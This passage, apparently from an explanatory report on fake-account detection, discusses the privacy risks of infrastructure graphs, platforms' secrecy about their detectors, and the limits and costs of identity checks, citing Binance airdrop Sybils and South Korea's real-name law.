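To build an infrastructure graph, a platform has to keep records of the devices and addresses that everyone uses. The graph then links people who may never have interacted on the platform, such as flatmates, colleagues or visitors to the same clinic. It could also link a person's anonymous account to the one under their real name. Follow graphs carry less of this risk, because users choose whom to follow and often do so in public.

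Outside researchers can't check the results because platforms don't share such data. Facebook withheld SynchroTrap's thresholds and the performance of its other detectors, and Google describes its signals as proprietary. Secrecy makes evasion harder and protects users' privacy, but it also means that only the companies can assess their own errors. Airdrops are the exception because anyone can read the payment records. This allowed Luo and colleagues to measure funding patterns, but it also allows anyone to trace an innocent person's payments.

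### Identity checks

Platforms could instead limit how many accounts one person can open. *ZAPs* (2026), a paper on distributing rewards in decentralised finance, uses Douceur's result to argue that, without outside proof of identity, open systems can make Sybil attacks expensive but can't prevent them. Requiring a text-message code adds about ten cents to the cost of an X account, and requiring an official document or a bank's records would add much more.

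Stronger checks don't eliminate fake accounts. Liu and colleagues studied a Binance airdrop involving a token meant for customers who had passed the exchange's identity check, yet 12% of the addresses in the dataset were Sybils. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop offering TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name verification. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but the owner can later sell it or let an LLM write its posts.

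Critics object that identity checks also burden people who have good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers and dissidents, and exclude people without documents. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services, and in 2012 the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement as a violation of free speech.
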